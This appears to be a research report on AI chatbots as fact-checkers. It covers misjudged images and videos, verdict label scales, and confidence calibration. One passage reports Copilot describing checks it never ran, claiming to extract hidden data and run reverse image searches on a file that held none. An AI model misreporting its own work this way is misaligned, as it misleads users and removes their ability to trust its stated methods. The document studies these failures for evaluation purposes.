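Most of the chatbot errors investigators have documented involve pictures and video. Chatbots have accepted fabricated images, dismissed real ones and placed genuine footage in the wrong city or year. Some have added false details to a correct verdict, and some have given opposite answers to the same question. Many of these mistakes happened during breaking news, when a search finds many reports about an event but none about a particular picture of it.

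The longest list of errors comes from Full Fact's trial. Its reporters recorded 33 before publishing their fact-checks, and the table groups these errors by the main mistake in each.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, edited or fictional picture accepted as real | 16 | A video game clip described as Israel's missile defences at work |
| Real footage given the wrong place, date or event | 10 | Spanish football fans described as protesters in Albania |
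| False statement accepted, or true one denied | 4 | Reform UK's promise to keep free prescriptions in Wales denied |
| Correct verdict with a false detail added | 2 | The King said to have intervened in London's affairs |
| Real footage called AI-generated | 1 | A 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates |

Models covered by the same entry did not always make the same mistake. Grok classified an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale.

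### Fake pictures of real events

In September 2026 a photograph spread on X that seemed to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at a White House dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. When Novak (2026) asked Grok about it for the Gizmodo article *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Grok called the picture real. When pressed, it answered that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event". Most of these details did match, because someone had altered a genuine photograph of the dinner. Checking the guests and the room could not expose the change, but finding the original online would have.

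Other chatbots did better with the same picture. ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised it as fake, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused together. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence to decide.

Several fakes on Full Fact's list depicted real events. A passenger nearly went out of a window on a Ryanair flight, and Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of that window as genuine. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly from Artemis II, a real NASA mission. Grok also accepted fake pictures of an arson attack in London and a children's funeral in Iran, both real events. In such cases a search confirms the event, and the chatbot apparently treats this as confirmation of the picture.

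*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes how Grok accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real. Grok based its answers on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, which covered the war but not the video.

In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested for NewsGuard whether chatbots could recognize AI-generated videos. They used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of provably false claims, then removed the visible watermark with a free tool. They uploaded each video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", for 40 prompts per chatbot. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 of the 40, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31.

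The test counted refusals as failures, so the chatbots called the fakes real somewhat less often than these figures suggest. OpenAI objected to Full Fact's trial because the prompts contained links instead of files, but that objection doesn't apply to this test. When Chomnalez and Marchl left the watermark on, the failure rate fell to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini.

An OpenAI executive told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. Gemini's app can recognise the invisible mark in images made with Google's tools, and it identified all five such images that NewsGuard tried. For other images, chatbots seem to rely on visible flaws, labels and published coverage.

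Chatbots can also misinterpret watermarks. *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, reports that Grok told users a video of an anaconda several hundred metres long was real, although it had noticed a ChatGPT watermark. Grok also treated part of a TikTok watermark on an AI-generated image as evidence that the image was authentic.

### Real pictures called fake

The opposite error appears only once on Full Fact's list, but testers who looked for it found it often. For CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs. Every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so with six.

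GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, saying that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. The photograph had appeared in the press, but the search missed it. As with the fake pictures, the chatbot judged the image by its search results. Sometimes a chatbot also called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the other way round.

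### The photographs of sleeping troops

A chatbot can also accept that a photograph is real but say it is old. In June 2025 President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of the troops sleeping on crowded floors, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted them on X the same day to criticise Trump.

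In *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, Tuquero (2025) traced for PolitiFact how a false claim about the photos spread. In one of the first replies to Newsom's post, a user asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that placed the soldiers at Kabul's airport during the US evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. Other users repeated the claim, and one made a video accusing Democrats of sharing old pictures. Grok also linked the photographs to Afghanistan in its replies on X.

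ChatGPT gave the photograph a title, "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)", and a date, 19 August 2021, and said it had first appeared three days later on DVIDS, the US military's public image archive. Tuquero searched the archive for those dates and found neither picture. Lead Stories (2025), in *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom*, checked all 78 images labelled "Afghanistan Evacuation" from 22 August and didn't find them either. Reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture, found none from before 9 June 2025.

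The archive details made the answer persuasive, but fact-checkers could also test them. Tuquero attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible statements with no basis in fact. The user who had posted the screenshot later ran a reverse image search, saw the Chronicle's article and accepted that the pictures were not from Afghanistan.

ChatGPT may have given other people a different wrong answer. The image forensics specialist Hany Farid, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), recalled that it had told some users the photograph was fake.

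In the Tow Center's test, Copilot claimed to have extracted a photograph's hidden data and run the image through three reverse image search engines, then concluded that John Smith had taken it in Moscow. The photograph showed an earthquake in Myanmar, and the uploaded file contained no hidden data. A chatbot's description of how it checked a picture can therefore be as unreliable as its verdict.

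The source of a chatbot's error is clearer in a case from October 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Democrats were passing off a 2017 video as a new "No Kings" protest in Boston. *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2025), a PolitiFact article, found that the footage was real and that five local television stations had aired similar views of the protest that day. Posts making the claim included a screenshot of a proposed Community Note, which an AI had written and raters had not approved. PolitiFact reported that some of Grok's replies repeated the false claim from that note.

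### Footage in the wrong place or year

Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test described a picture in words and then searched the web for the description, but one description can fit many pictures. The chatbot o4-mini-high misidentified a photograph from the 2023 earthquake in Morocco as one from wartime Ukraine, because pictures from both places showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. A reverse image search instead turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches.

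CJR counted an answer as fully correct only if it gave the right place, date and photographer for a photo. This was a strict standard, since someone checking a viral post rarely needs the photographer's name. Only 14 of 280 answers met it. GPT-5 met it just over a quarter of the time, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. The chatbots did best on places and worst on photographers, and when they got the place wrong, they often got the rest wrong too.

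Perplexity correctly recognised a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with "Venice Beach" on it and placed the floods in Venice.

In another case, Grok gave too little weight to text in a video. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, users asked it about footage that supposedly showed an Indian attack on the port of Karachi. Grok replied that the video probably showed Indian missile strikes in Pakistan, but Alt News traced it to a plane crash in Philadelphia. Grok had noticed a sign reading "DUNKIN", from the American doughnut chain, but suggested it might come from an unrelated frame.

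Grok sometimes seems to rely on the text of a post instead of the video. In September 2025 an Indian lawyer shared a clip of a politician reciting a Sanskrit hymn and wrote that all members of parliament should be able to recite the preamble to the constitution like that. When a user asked what the politician's words meant, Grok summarised the preamble.

Different models can also misidentify the same picture in different ways. On Full Fact's list, Grok took a traffic jam in Armenia for people fleeing fuel shortages in Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada. Four of the five models mistook a video of a London march in September 2025 for a later march by the same movement, in May 2026. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) explains that Grok had earlier mistaken a Metropolitan Police video of the September march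 for a 2020 protest in Trafalgar Square, although landmarks showed a different street.

### Right verdicts with false details

Full Fact asked the models whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies. The links it cited led to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. The search had apparently found other invented royal stories, which the model used without checking.

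Grok made a similar error when it invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani. When asked whether Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned Mamdani from the country, Grok correctly said no, but then claimed that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". Full Fact did not establish where the quotation came from.

Studies that reduce each reply to a label would count both answers as correct, so their accuracy figures overstate the share of replies that contain no false statement. The size of the overstatement is unknown because the large studies of Grok's replies on X have not checked the supporting details.

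### Opposite answers to one question

DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out the nearly 130,000 related to the conflict and sorted these by topic, but did not check them all for accuracy. Its evidence on accuracy comes from a handful of viral posts and accounts that many people had asked about.

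An AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which its uploader presented as Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion, drew more than 6.8 million views. The uploader tagged Grok to prove that the video was real, but Grok contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Until a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% said that it showed damage at a different airport.

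Some of the contradictory replies came within the same minute. If 31% of replies confirmed the video and the rest did not, two people who asked before the note appeared had a 43% chance (2 × 0.31 × 0.69) of getting conflicting answers.

Grok's misreading of the video explains part of this. It claimed the footage contained the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Chance probably also played a part, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The evidence also changed. After the Community Note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though it still treated the footage as real in some replies.

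Grok also gave inconsistent answers about who ran some accounts. It told one user that the popular account Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, and told another that it was not. X labelled the account as commentary, but it also had a blue tick, which anyone can now buy.

Grok was more consistent about a written rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The user who posted the rumour had posted it before as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 replies, Grok kept answering that it could not verify the claim. One rumour is not enough to conclude that Grok handles text more reliably than video, but a written claim at least reaches the model in the same form each time.

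Asking a chatbot about the same picture repeatedly can reveal this kind of guessing. DW asked Grok for the date, place and origin of an AI-generated image of a burning aircraft hangar. Grok named several real incidents, including ones in Denver, Ho Chi Minh City and Salisbury, England, and missed the upside-down tail fins on some of the planes.

A user's reply can also change a chatbot's answer. In July 2025, Grok said a video of a driver hitting a scooter rider twice came from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. An Alt News journalist replied that it came from Jammu and shared a police statement, and Grok corrected itself. Accepting corrections is useful when the user has good evidence, but a chatbot that accepted every correction would be easy to mislead.

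### How typical these errors are

These cases show how chatbots go wrong but not how often, because Full Fact's list omits the number of questions asked. The list still allows a rough comparison between models if they all received mostly the same questions. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Grok accepted 13 of the 16 fabrications as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one. The comparison would mislead if Full Fact had added some models later than others, or if some models declined to answer more often.

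In the tests with a known number of questions, the testers chose the material. The Tow Center used only real photographs and NewsGuard used only fake videos, so neither rate applies directly to a user who doesn't know whether a picture or video is real. Both tests also predate the newest models, and the chatbots' answers about the state dinner suggest that some may have improved.

The errors found also depend on the questions examined. In 27 of Full Fact's 33 entries (82%), the error concerned a picture or video. In Wack and Warren's sample, only about 5% of the queries that Grok answered concerned the authenticity of an image or video, and about 90% concerned a stated claim. Fact-checkers look for viral falsehoods, many of which are pictures.

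As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot is wrong on 60% of questions about images and 20% of all other questions. In 1,000 questions with Wack and Warren's mix, the 50 about images lead to 30 errors and the other 950 lead to 190. Questions about images then account for only 14% of the errors, even though the chatbot is three times as likely to get them wrong. Most of the wrong answers people receive may therefore be about ordinary statements, and investigators have documented those errors much less.

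The 5% figure is probably too low. Wack and Warren's search phrases did not include "is this real", a natural way to ask about a picture. Claude classified the queries from the text of each post, without its images, so it may have counted "is this true?" under a captioned fake photograph as a question about the caption. The human coders did not check Claude's labels for question type. Even at 5%, the sample implies about 260 answered questions a day about images.

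The share of questions about images also probably rises when news breaks. Wack and Warren's sample ends too early to test this, just as the 2026 war with Iran began. In DFRLab's data from the 2025 war, verification and misinformation made up nearly half of Grok's posts about the conflict. Bobek and colleagues, using a different method, classed 17.8% of all requests that spring as verification. DFRLab did not separate images from written claims, so the size of any rise in the share of image questions is unknown.

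In the made-up example, if 30% of questions were about images, they would cause 180 of the 320 errors, or 56%. Mantzarlis's examples of Grok confidently spreading misinformation all involve breaking news, including the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney. After that attack, a deepfake video showed Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, cancelling all Pakistani visas. Alt News found that Grok called the video authentic and supported its answer with a real speech Albanese had given months earlier.

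Chatbots also get written claims wrong in breaking news. During the 2025 Israel-Iran war, a rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. NewsGuard found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both wrongly confirmed it (Chopra, 2025, *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, AFP). Comparing the two bots' answers would not have revealed the error.

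## Which verdict labels to use

A checker with only two labels, true and false, can't express doubt and must call a half-right claim one or the other. Longer scales allow for partial truth, but people and chatbots agree much less often on the middle labels. "Mixed" is the least useful label because checkers give it to claims with quite different problems. Giving one verdict on the central claim and stating any other problem separately works better.

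### The label sets in use

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of language models as fact-checkers, points out that fact-checkers share no standard way of grading truth. The table compares the main sets of labels.

| Label set | Doubt a checker can express | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True, false | None | Partial truth, missing context, missing evidence |
| True, mixed, false | The claim is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong | The reason |
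| Five points from true to false | How much of the claim is accurate | Whether evidence is thin or contradictory |
| PolitiFact's six points | How much of the claim is accurate, and whether it is ridiculous | Whether a half-true claim contains an error or lacks context |
| Snopes's ratings | How much is accurate, or a specific fault such as a wrong caption | How serious that fault is |
| Community Notes | Anything the note's text explains | Whether a post without a note is accurate or unchecked |

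A single PolitiFact label can cover several problems. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines "half true" as partly right but missing something important or taken out of context. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether a figure is wrong or whether every figure is right but the overall impression is wrong. When a statement makes several assertions, PolitiFact looks at each and then rates the whole, so one label can also cover both a true part and a false part.

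The sixth label, "pants on fire", means that a claim is inaccurate and ridiculous. Calling a claim ridiculous adds nothing about its accuracy, so Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, merged the label with "false" before testing Meta's Llama models on claims from PolitiFact.

Snopes has five ordinary ratings and several that name a particular fault, including "outdated", "miscaptioned" and "satire", as Penn State explains. The specific labels suit viral posts well. If a user asks about real footage of a 2020 fire that someone has presented as new, "miscaptioned" identifies the problem, while both "true" and "false" would mislead. Full Fact avoids having to choose a label by publishing its reasoning without a rating.

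### Why Community Notes can't confirm a post

X says Community Notes are meant to add context to potentially misleading posts. Volunteers can also write notes saying a post is accurate, but X never displays them. According to Wack and Warren, X stopped giving these notes a status in March 2022, explaining that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. X resumed later that year, but it still doesn't let these notes earn the "Helpful" status required for display. X's documentation mentions a plan to change this.

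Wack and Warren also examined the scoring program as it stood in August 2026. The two rules that can promote a note to display both skip notes that call a post accurate. The rejection rules still apply to those notes, and one applies only to them.

Volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on 1,557 of the posts that users asked Grok about. These notes made up 27.3% of all notes on posts in the sample. Of the ratings on confirming notes, 60.6% were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for critical notes. This is weak support for displaying confirming notes, because the raw ratings did not pick out the accurate posts. The "helpful" share for confirming notes was 62.2% on posts that Grok judged false and 58.6% on posts it judged true. X's own scoring might do better.

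A missing note on X is almost no evidence that a post is accurate, though readers may read it that way because X displays only critical notes. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Among posts with a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true, and the share rises only to about 52.8% among those without a displayed note.

A displayed note also puts many kinds of complaint, such as a false central claim, unfair framing or outdated information, under one classification, "potentially misleading". People have to read the note to learn which applies.

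### Disagreement gathers in the middle

In Lenz's study, *Beyond Benchmarks*, at least three of the five models chose the same label for 885 of the 997 claims. The table shows how often the remaining models chose it too.

| Majority label | Claims | All five models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly true | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly false | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

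For 235 claims, a majority of the models chose the same one of the three middle labels, but they were unanimous on only 17 of those claims. Lim found the same pattern when she compared PolitiFact and the Washington Post, which agreed much less on ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false" than on outright falsehoods and obvious truths. PolitiFact's own editors, who settle each rating as a panel, sometimes split over whether a claim is half true or mostly true, according to the American Press Institute.

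Part of the gap in Lenz's table arises because a model that misjudges a "true" claim can err only towards "false", while one that misjudges a "mixed" claim can err in either direction. If each model independently chose "true" for a true claim 88.4% of the time, all five would do so 54% of the time (0.884⁵ ≈ 0.54). If the same models erred 11.6% of the time in each direction on a middling claim, each would choose the right label 76.8% of the time, and all five would agree on about 27% of such claims. The actual figure is 7%, so something else must also make the middle labels harder to agree on.

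Lenz suggests that claims with a settled answer are easier to judge, and that models differ on where one label ends and the next begins. How often the models used each label supports the second explanation. Google's Gemini gave a middle label to about 16% of claims and Perplexity's Sonar to about 56%, although both had the same written definitions. Gemini called 60% of claims "true" and Sonar 32%, but the figures for "true" and "mostly true" combined are 67% and 60%. Sonar probably gives "mostly true" to many claims that Gemini calls "true", though these totals don't show how the two models labeled each claim.

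A user comparing two bots should therefore worry less when one rates a claim "true" and the other "mostly true" than when their verdicts fall on opposite sides of the scale. The smaller difference still matters when the caveat is important, as in a claim about the dose of a medicine. Lenz's models were two or more steps apart on 30% of health claims and 13% of history claims.

### How coarser scoring raises agreement

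Agreement is much higher when neighbouring labels count as a match. PolitiFact and the Post gave identical ratings to 64% of the statements Lim compared, and ratings within one step of each other to 92%. Lenz's five models all chose the same label on 37% of claims, and labels within one step of each other on 77%.

The two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable, because five raters have more chances to differ than two. Lenz's counts allow a fairer comparison, between pairs of models. All ten pairs were within one step on the 765 claims where all five models were. On the other claims, the range of the five verdicts limits how many pairs could have been more than one step apart. The average pair of models was therefore within one step on between 85% and 94% of claims. This range includes Lim's 92%, and the models' average rate of identical verdicts (63.4%) also nearly equals hers. The claims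 were very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but the models' disagreements do not look unusually large.

Merging labels has a similar effect, but it also discards information. In the extreme case, a scale with a single label would produce perfect agreement and carry no information. Sahitaj and colleagues tested versions of PolitiFact's scale with five, three and two labels. In their data, a claim's rating carries about 2.3 bits of information with five labels, 1.5 with three and 1.0 with two, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

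Testers who use only two labels also have to decide how to label claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and their choices differ. Sahitaj and colleagues counted "half true" as true. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) counted "mixture" as false, on the grounds that a statement with true and false elements is inaccurate overall. It also counted "unproven" as false.

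How a test counts half-true claims can change a bot's score more than a better model would. Of the claims Sahitaj and colleagues used, 19.8% were half true. Counting these as true makes 52.7% of all the claims true, while counting them as false makes 32.9% true. Both figures are higher than in PolitiFact's full archive because the researchers left out social media posts, most of which PolitiFact had rated false. A bot that always answered "false" would score 47% under the first rule and 67% under the second. A test with two labels should therefore report how it counted the half-true claims or score them separately.

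Even with a fixed rule, the dividing line separates some neighbouring ratings, as it did in Lim's draft. Poynter counted 15 conflicts among the 71 statements there, which means 79% agreement. That is higher than when labels must be identical, but lower than when neighbouring labels count as agreement.

Very fine scales don't help much either. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), crowd workers rated fact-checked statements on scales of three, six and 100 levels, and their ratings matched the experts' about equally well on all three. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) presents the same comparison and notes one exception, the 100-level scale on statements from an Australian fact-checker. On every scale, workers had trouble separating PolitiFact's "pants on fire" claims from its "false" ones.

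### What "mixed" means when a bot says it

In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's answers counted as true for 40.0% of posts, false for 37.9%, mixed for 20.0% and declined for 2.1%. When Perplexity checked a sample of 200 mixed answers, it reached a clear conclusion on 167 of the central claims and judged 100 of those accurate, or 60%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. If Perplexity is a fair judge, a "mixed" verdict from Grok means little more than that the main claim is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

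The coding instructions may explain why these claims lean towards true. Claude was to code a reply as true if Grok affirmed the claim "fully or with minor caveats", but as false if Grok rejected it "fully or mostly". A reply that mostly affirmed a claim but added a serious caveat could therefore be coded as mixed, while one that mostly rejected a claim was coded as false.

Claude also used the "mixed" label for replies in which Grok had found nothing. In the sample of 100 replies that two people also sorted, Claude coded 21 as mixed and one as declined. One person coded 14 as mixed and seven as declined, and the other coded 19 as mixed and six as declined. The total without a clear verdict was similar for all three, at 22 for Claude and 21 and 25 for the people, but Claude rarely distinguished "partly right" from "can't tell".

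At least four situations can lead a bot to a mixed verdict. Suppose a viral post says that a city closed its only maternity ward after births fell by half.

- **Partly true.** The ward did close, but births fell by a tenth.
- **Misleading in context.** Both facts are right, but a larger ward opened nearby in the same week.
- **Sources in conflict.** The hospital's figures show births falling by half, and the city's figures show almost no change.
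- **Nothing known yet.** The post is ten minutes old, and neither the hospital nor the city has commented.

Each of these cases calls for a different response from the reader. If the post is partly true, the reader can repeat the accurate part. If it is misleading, the reader needs the missing fact. If sources conflict, it makes sense to look at how each one counts births, and if nothing is known, it makes sense to wait. The label "Mixed" doesn't help the reader choose among these responses, and neither does a scale of degrees, because all four posts could plausibly land near the middle of it.

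Some label sets do separate the cases. Sahitaj and colleagues mention sets with labels such as "supported", "refuted", "cherry-picked" and "not enough evidence". "Cherry-picked" fits the second version of the post, and "not enough evidence" fits the fourth. These labels take more work to assign, because the checker has to identify the fault as well as judge the claim.

Wack and Warren's instructions to Perplexity suggest a simpler format. The model first had to decide whether the central claim was true, with "cannot determine" as an option, and then give a stricter verdict that could be mixed. It reached a yes or no on the central claim for 522 of the 600 sampled posts. A yes or no isn't enough, though, because the second version of the maternity post would get a yes. For a viral claim, the most useful verdict is a judgement of the central claim (true, false or can't tell) followed by a short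 statement of any fault in the details, context or sources.

### What written definitions achieve

The written definition of a label can determine how people classify doubtful claims. In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues told experts to reserve "false" for clear contradictions backed by evidence and to answer "true" otherwise, even when a claim was ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement. This rule suits tests for definite errors in chatbots' answers, where the tester wants to avoid wrongly marking claims as false. It works badly for rumours, because "true" would include every claim that nobody can disprove.

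Other rules make an unproven rumour more likely to be labelled "false". PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the person who makes a claim, and the study of open-source models counted "unproven" as false. The same rumour could therefore be "true" in one test and "false" in another, even when nobody disputes the evidence.

Definitions work well when the answer depends on something a checker can look up. Wilde and colleagues had experts sort cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. After they refined the guidelines, agreement on the same set of sources rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.83 when experts who hadn't helped write the guidelines applied them to new sources. But agreement on whether a state controlled a news outlet fell from 0.93 in development to 0.69 on the new sources, although the samples were small.

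Agreement on whether a claim was true was still much lower, at 0.47 in development and 0.39 on new claims, even with a written rule and only two labels. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the rule. For example, experts could agree on which governments had criticised the UN Security Council but disagree on whether these were "most states".

Definitions may also make a model's verdicts more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, when users phrase the same request differently. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, had two small, older models label 1,200 PolitiFact claims, using 20 prompt wordings with the same labelling criteria. The labels changed less than they did in a task of sorting questions by type. Part of that consistency comes from the scoring, because Liu gave partial credit for neighbouring ratings but none in the question task.

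Lenz's models had a definition for every label but still differed widely in how often they used the middle ones. "Mostly true" meant "largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions", which leaves each model to decide what is minor. A tester could also set a threshold for each claim, for example that "most states" means more than half of the UN's members. That would remove many disagreements, but someone would have to write each threshold in advance, and users who tag a bot under a post don't supply one.

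## Whether stated confidence and refusals to answer track error

A chatbot can express doubt about a verdict by stating low confidence or by declining to answer. Either signal is useful only if the doubtful verdicts are wrong, or divide professional fact-checkers, more often than the rest. Chatbots' stated confidence carries some information, but it is usually too high. How often they decline depends heavily on the wording of the request. Disagreement among several chatbots may be a better warning sign.

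### Measuring doubt

To measure calibration, a tester groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all verdicts) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

As a made-up example, suppose a bot gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence.

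| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76 | 60 | 79% | 16 points |
| 70% | 24 | 12 | 50% | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.76 × 0.16 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.17, so the bot's confidence is on average 17 points too high.

Suppose the bot abstains on the 24 claims where it was less confident. Its coverage, the share of claims that get a verdict, falls from 100% to 76%. Its selective accuracy, the share of those verdicts that are right, rises from 72% to 79%. But about a quarter of the people who asked get no answer, and half of them would have got a correct one.

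A bot that abstained on 24 claims at random would stay at 72%, so the gain shows that the refusals fell on weaker verdicts. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measure this with the share of errors a model withheld and the share of right answers it kept. The made-up bot withheld 12 of its 28 errors (43%) and kept 60 of its 72 right answers (83%). Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives 0.26, on a scale where random refusals score 0 and a bot that withholds every error and keeps every right answer scores 1.

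Good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. If a bot was right 72% of the time and attached "72%" to every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but readers couldn't tell which verdicts to doubt. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The made-up overconfident bot, which is right on 79% of its "95%" verdicts and 50% of its "70%" verdicts, scores about 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.20 of the bot that always states 72%. Relabelling its verdicts as 79% and 50% would improve its score to 0.19. A tester can therefore correct overconfidence with enough checked verdicts to work out how often the bot is right at each stated confidence.

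Whether a bot should answer also depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong verdict does λ times as much harm as a right one does good, the bot should answer only when its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 3, the threshold is 75%, so the made-up bot should give its more confident verdicts and withhold the others. When λ is 5, the threshold is 83% and the bot should withhold every verdict, but it would keep answering if it used its stated "95%" as its chance of being right.

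### Confidence in Lenz's study

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the five models also rated their certainty in each verdict from 1 to 10. They gave 76% of their answers a 9 or 10, and their average ratings ranged from 8.2 for Claude to 9.5 for Gemini. Read as percentages, the ratings average about 90%. If each claim has exactly one right label, at least 23% of the verdicts were wrong, so the models would be overconfident by at least 13 points. The comparison is rough because Lenz did not define the scale as a probability and many of the models' disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

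The models' confidence scores agreed less than their verdicts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 against 0.77. Some of this difference arises because the scores bunched near the top of the scale, which makes chance matches more likely and so lowers alpha. But the models also used the scale differently. Gemini scored 69% of claims at 10, compared with 18% for Claude, so an 8 was ordinary for Claude but rare for Gemini.

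Gemini also gave 24 claims a score of 1 and never used the numbers from 2 to 7. Its verdicts on all 24 were a plain "true" or "false", and the models' verdicts differed less on those claims than on the rest. Gemini may have been using a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full certainty. If so, a user who saw "confidence: 1 out of 10" would have mistaken full certainty for very low confidence.

Confidence was more informative when Lenz combined the five scores. The table groups claims by the lowest score any model gave. The middle row's figure follows from Lenz's totals.

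| Lowest confidence | Claims | Verdicts two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 149 | 54% |
| 7 or 8 | 397 | about 35% |
| 9 or 10 | 451 | 3% |

On the 126 claims where all five models gave a 10, no two verdicts were that far apart. A site that published verdicts only when every model was very confident would cover 45% of the claims and avoid almost all serious disagreement. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so we don't know whether the site would also avoid errors.

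Part of the pattern comes from which labels the models chose. They gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 to 92% of their "true" verdicts but to only 49% of their "mostly true" ones and 46% of their "mixed" ones. A low score often means that a model chose a middle label, and models disagree more about those anyway. Lenz concludes that one model's confidence can't separate contested claims from settled ones, but its tables don't test this directly because they use the lowest of five scores, while someone who asks a single bot sees only one.

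### Confidence in tests with known answers

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research consistently found models overconfident across subjects and ways of asking. The best recent models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guessing strategy.

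ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. This is a weak example, since its score and Claude's are the same to three decimal places. The difference between models from the same company is more important. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, more than three times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%. A confidence figure from "Gemini" therefore means little without the exact model's name. Larger models were generally better calibrated, and GPT-5 did worse when it spent less effort on reasoning.

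These questions are quite unlike viral claims. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, tested models on fact-checking datasets without letting them search. They compared the confidence a model stated with an estimate built from two other signals. One was the probability the model internally assigned to answering "true" rather than "false". The other was whether its explanations agreed when it had to assume first that the claim was true and then that it was false. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a well-informed model will mention Canberra both times, while explanations that contradict each other suggest a guess.

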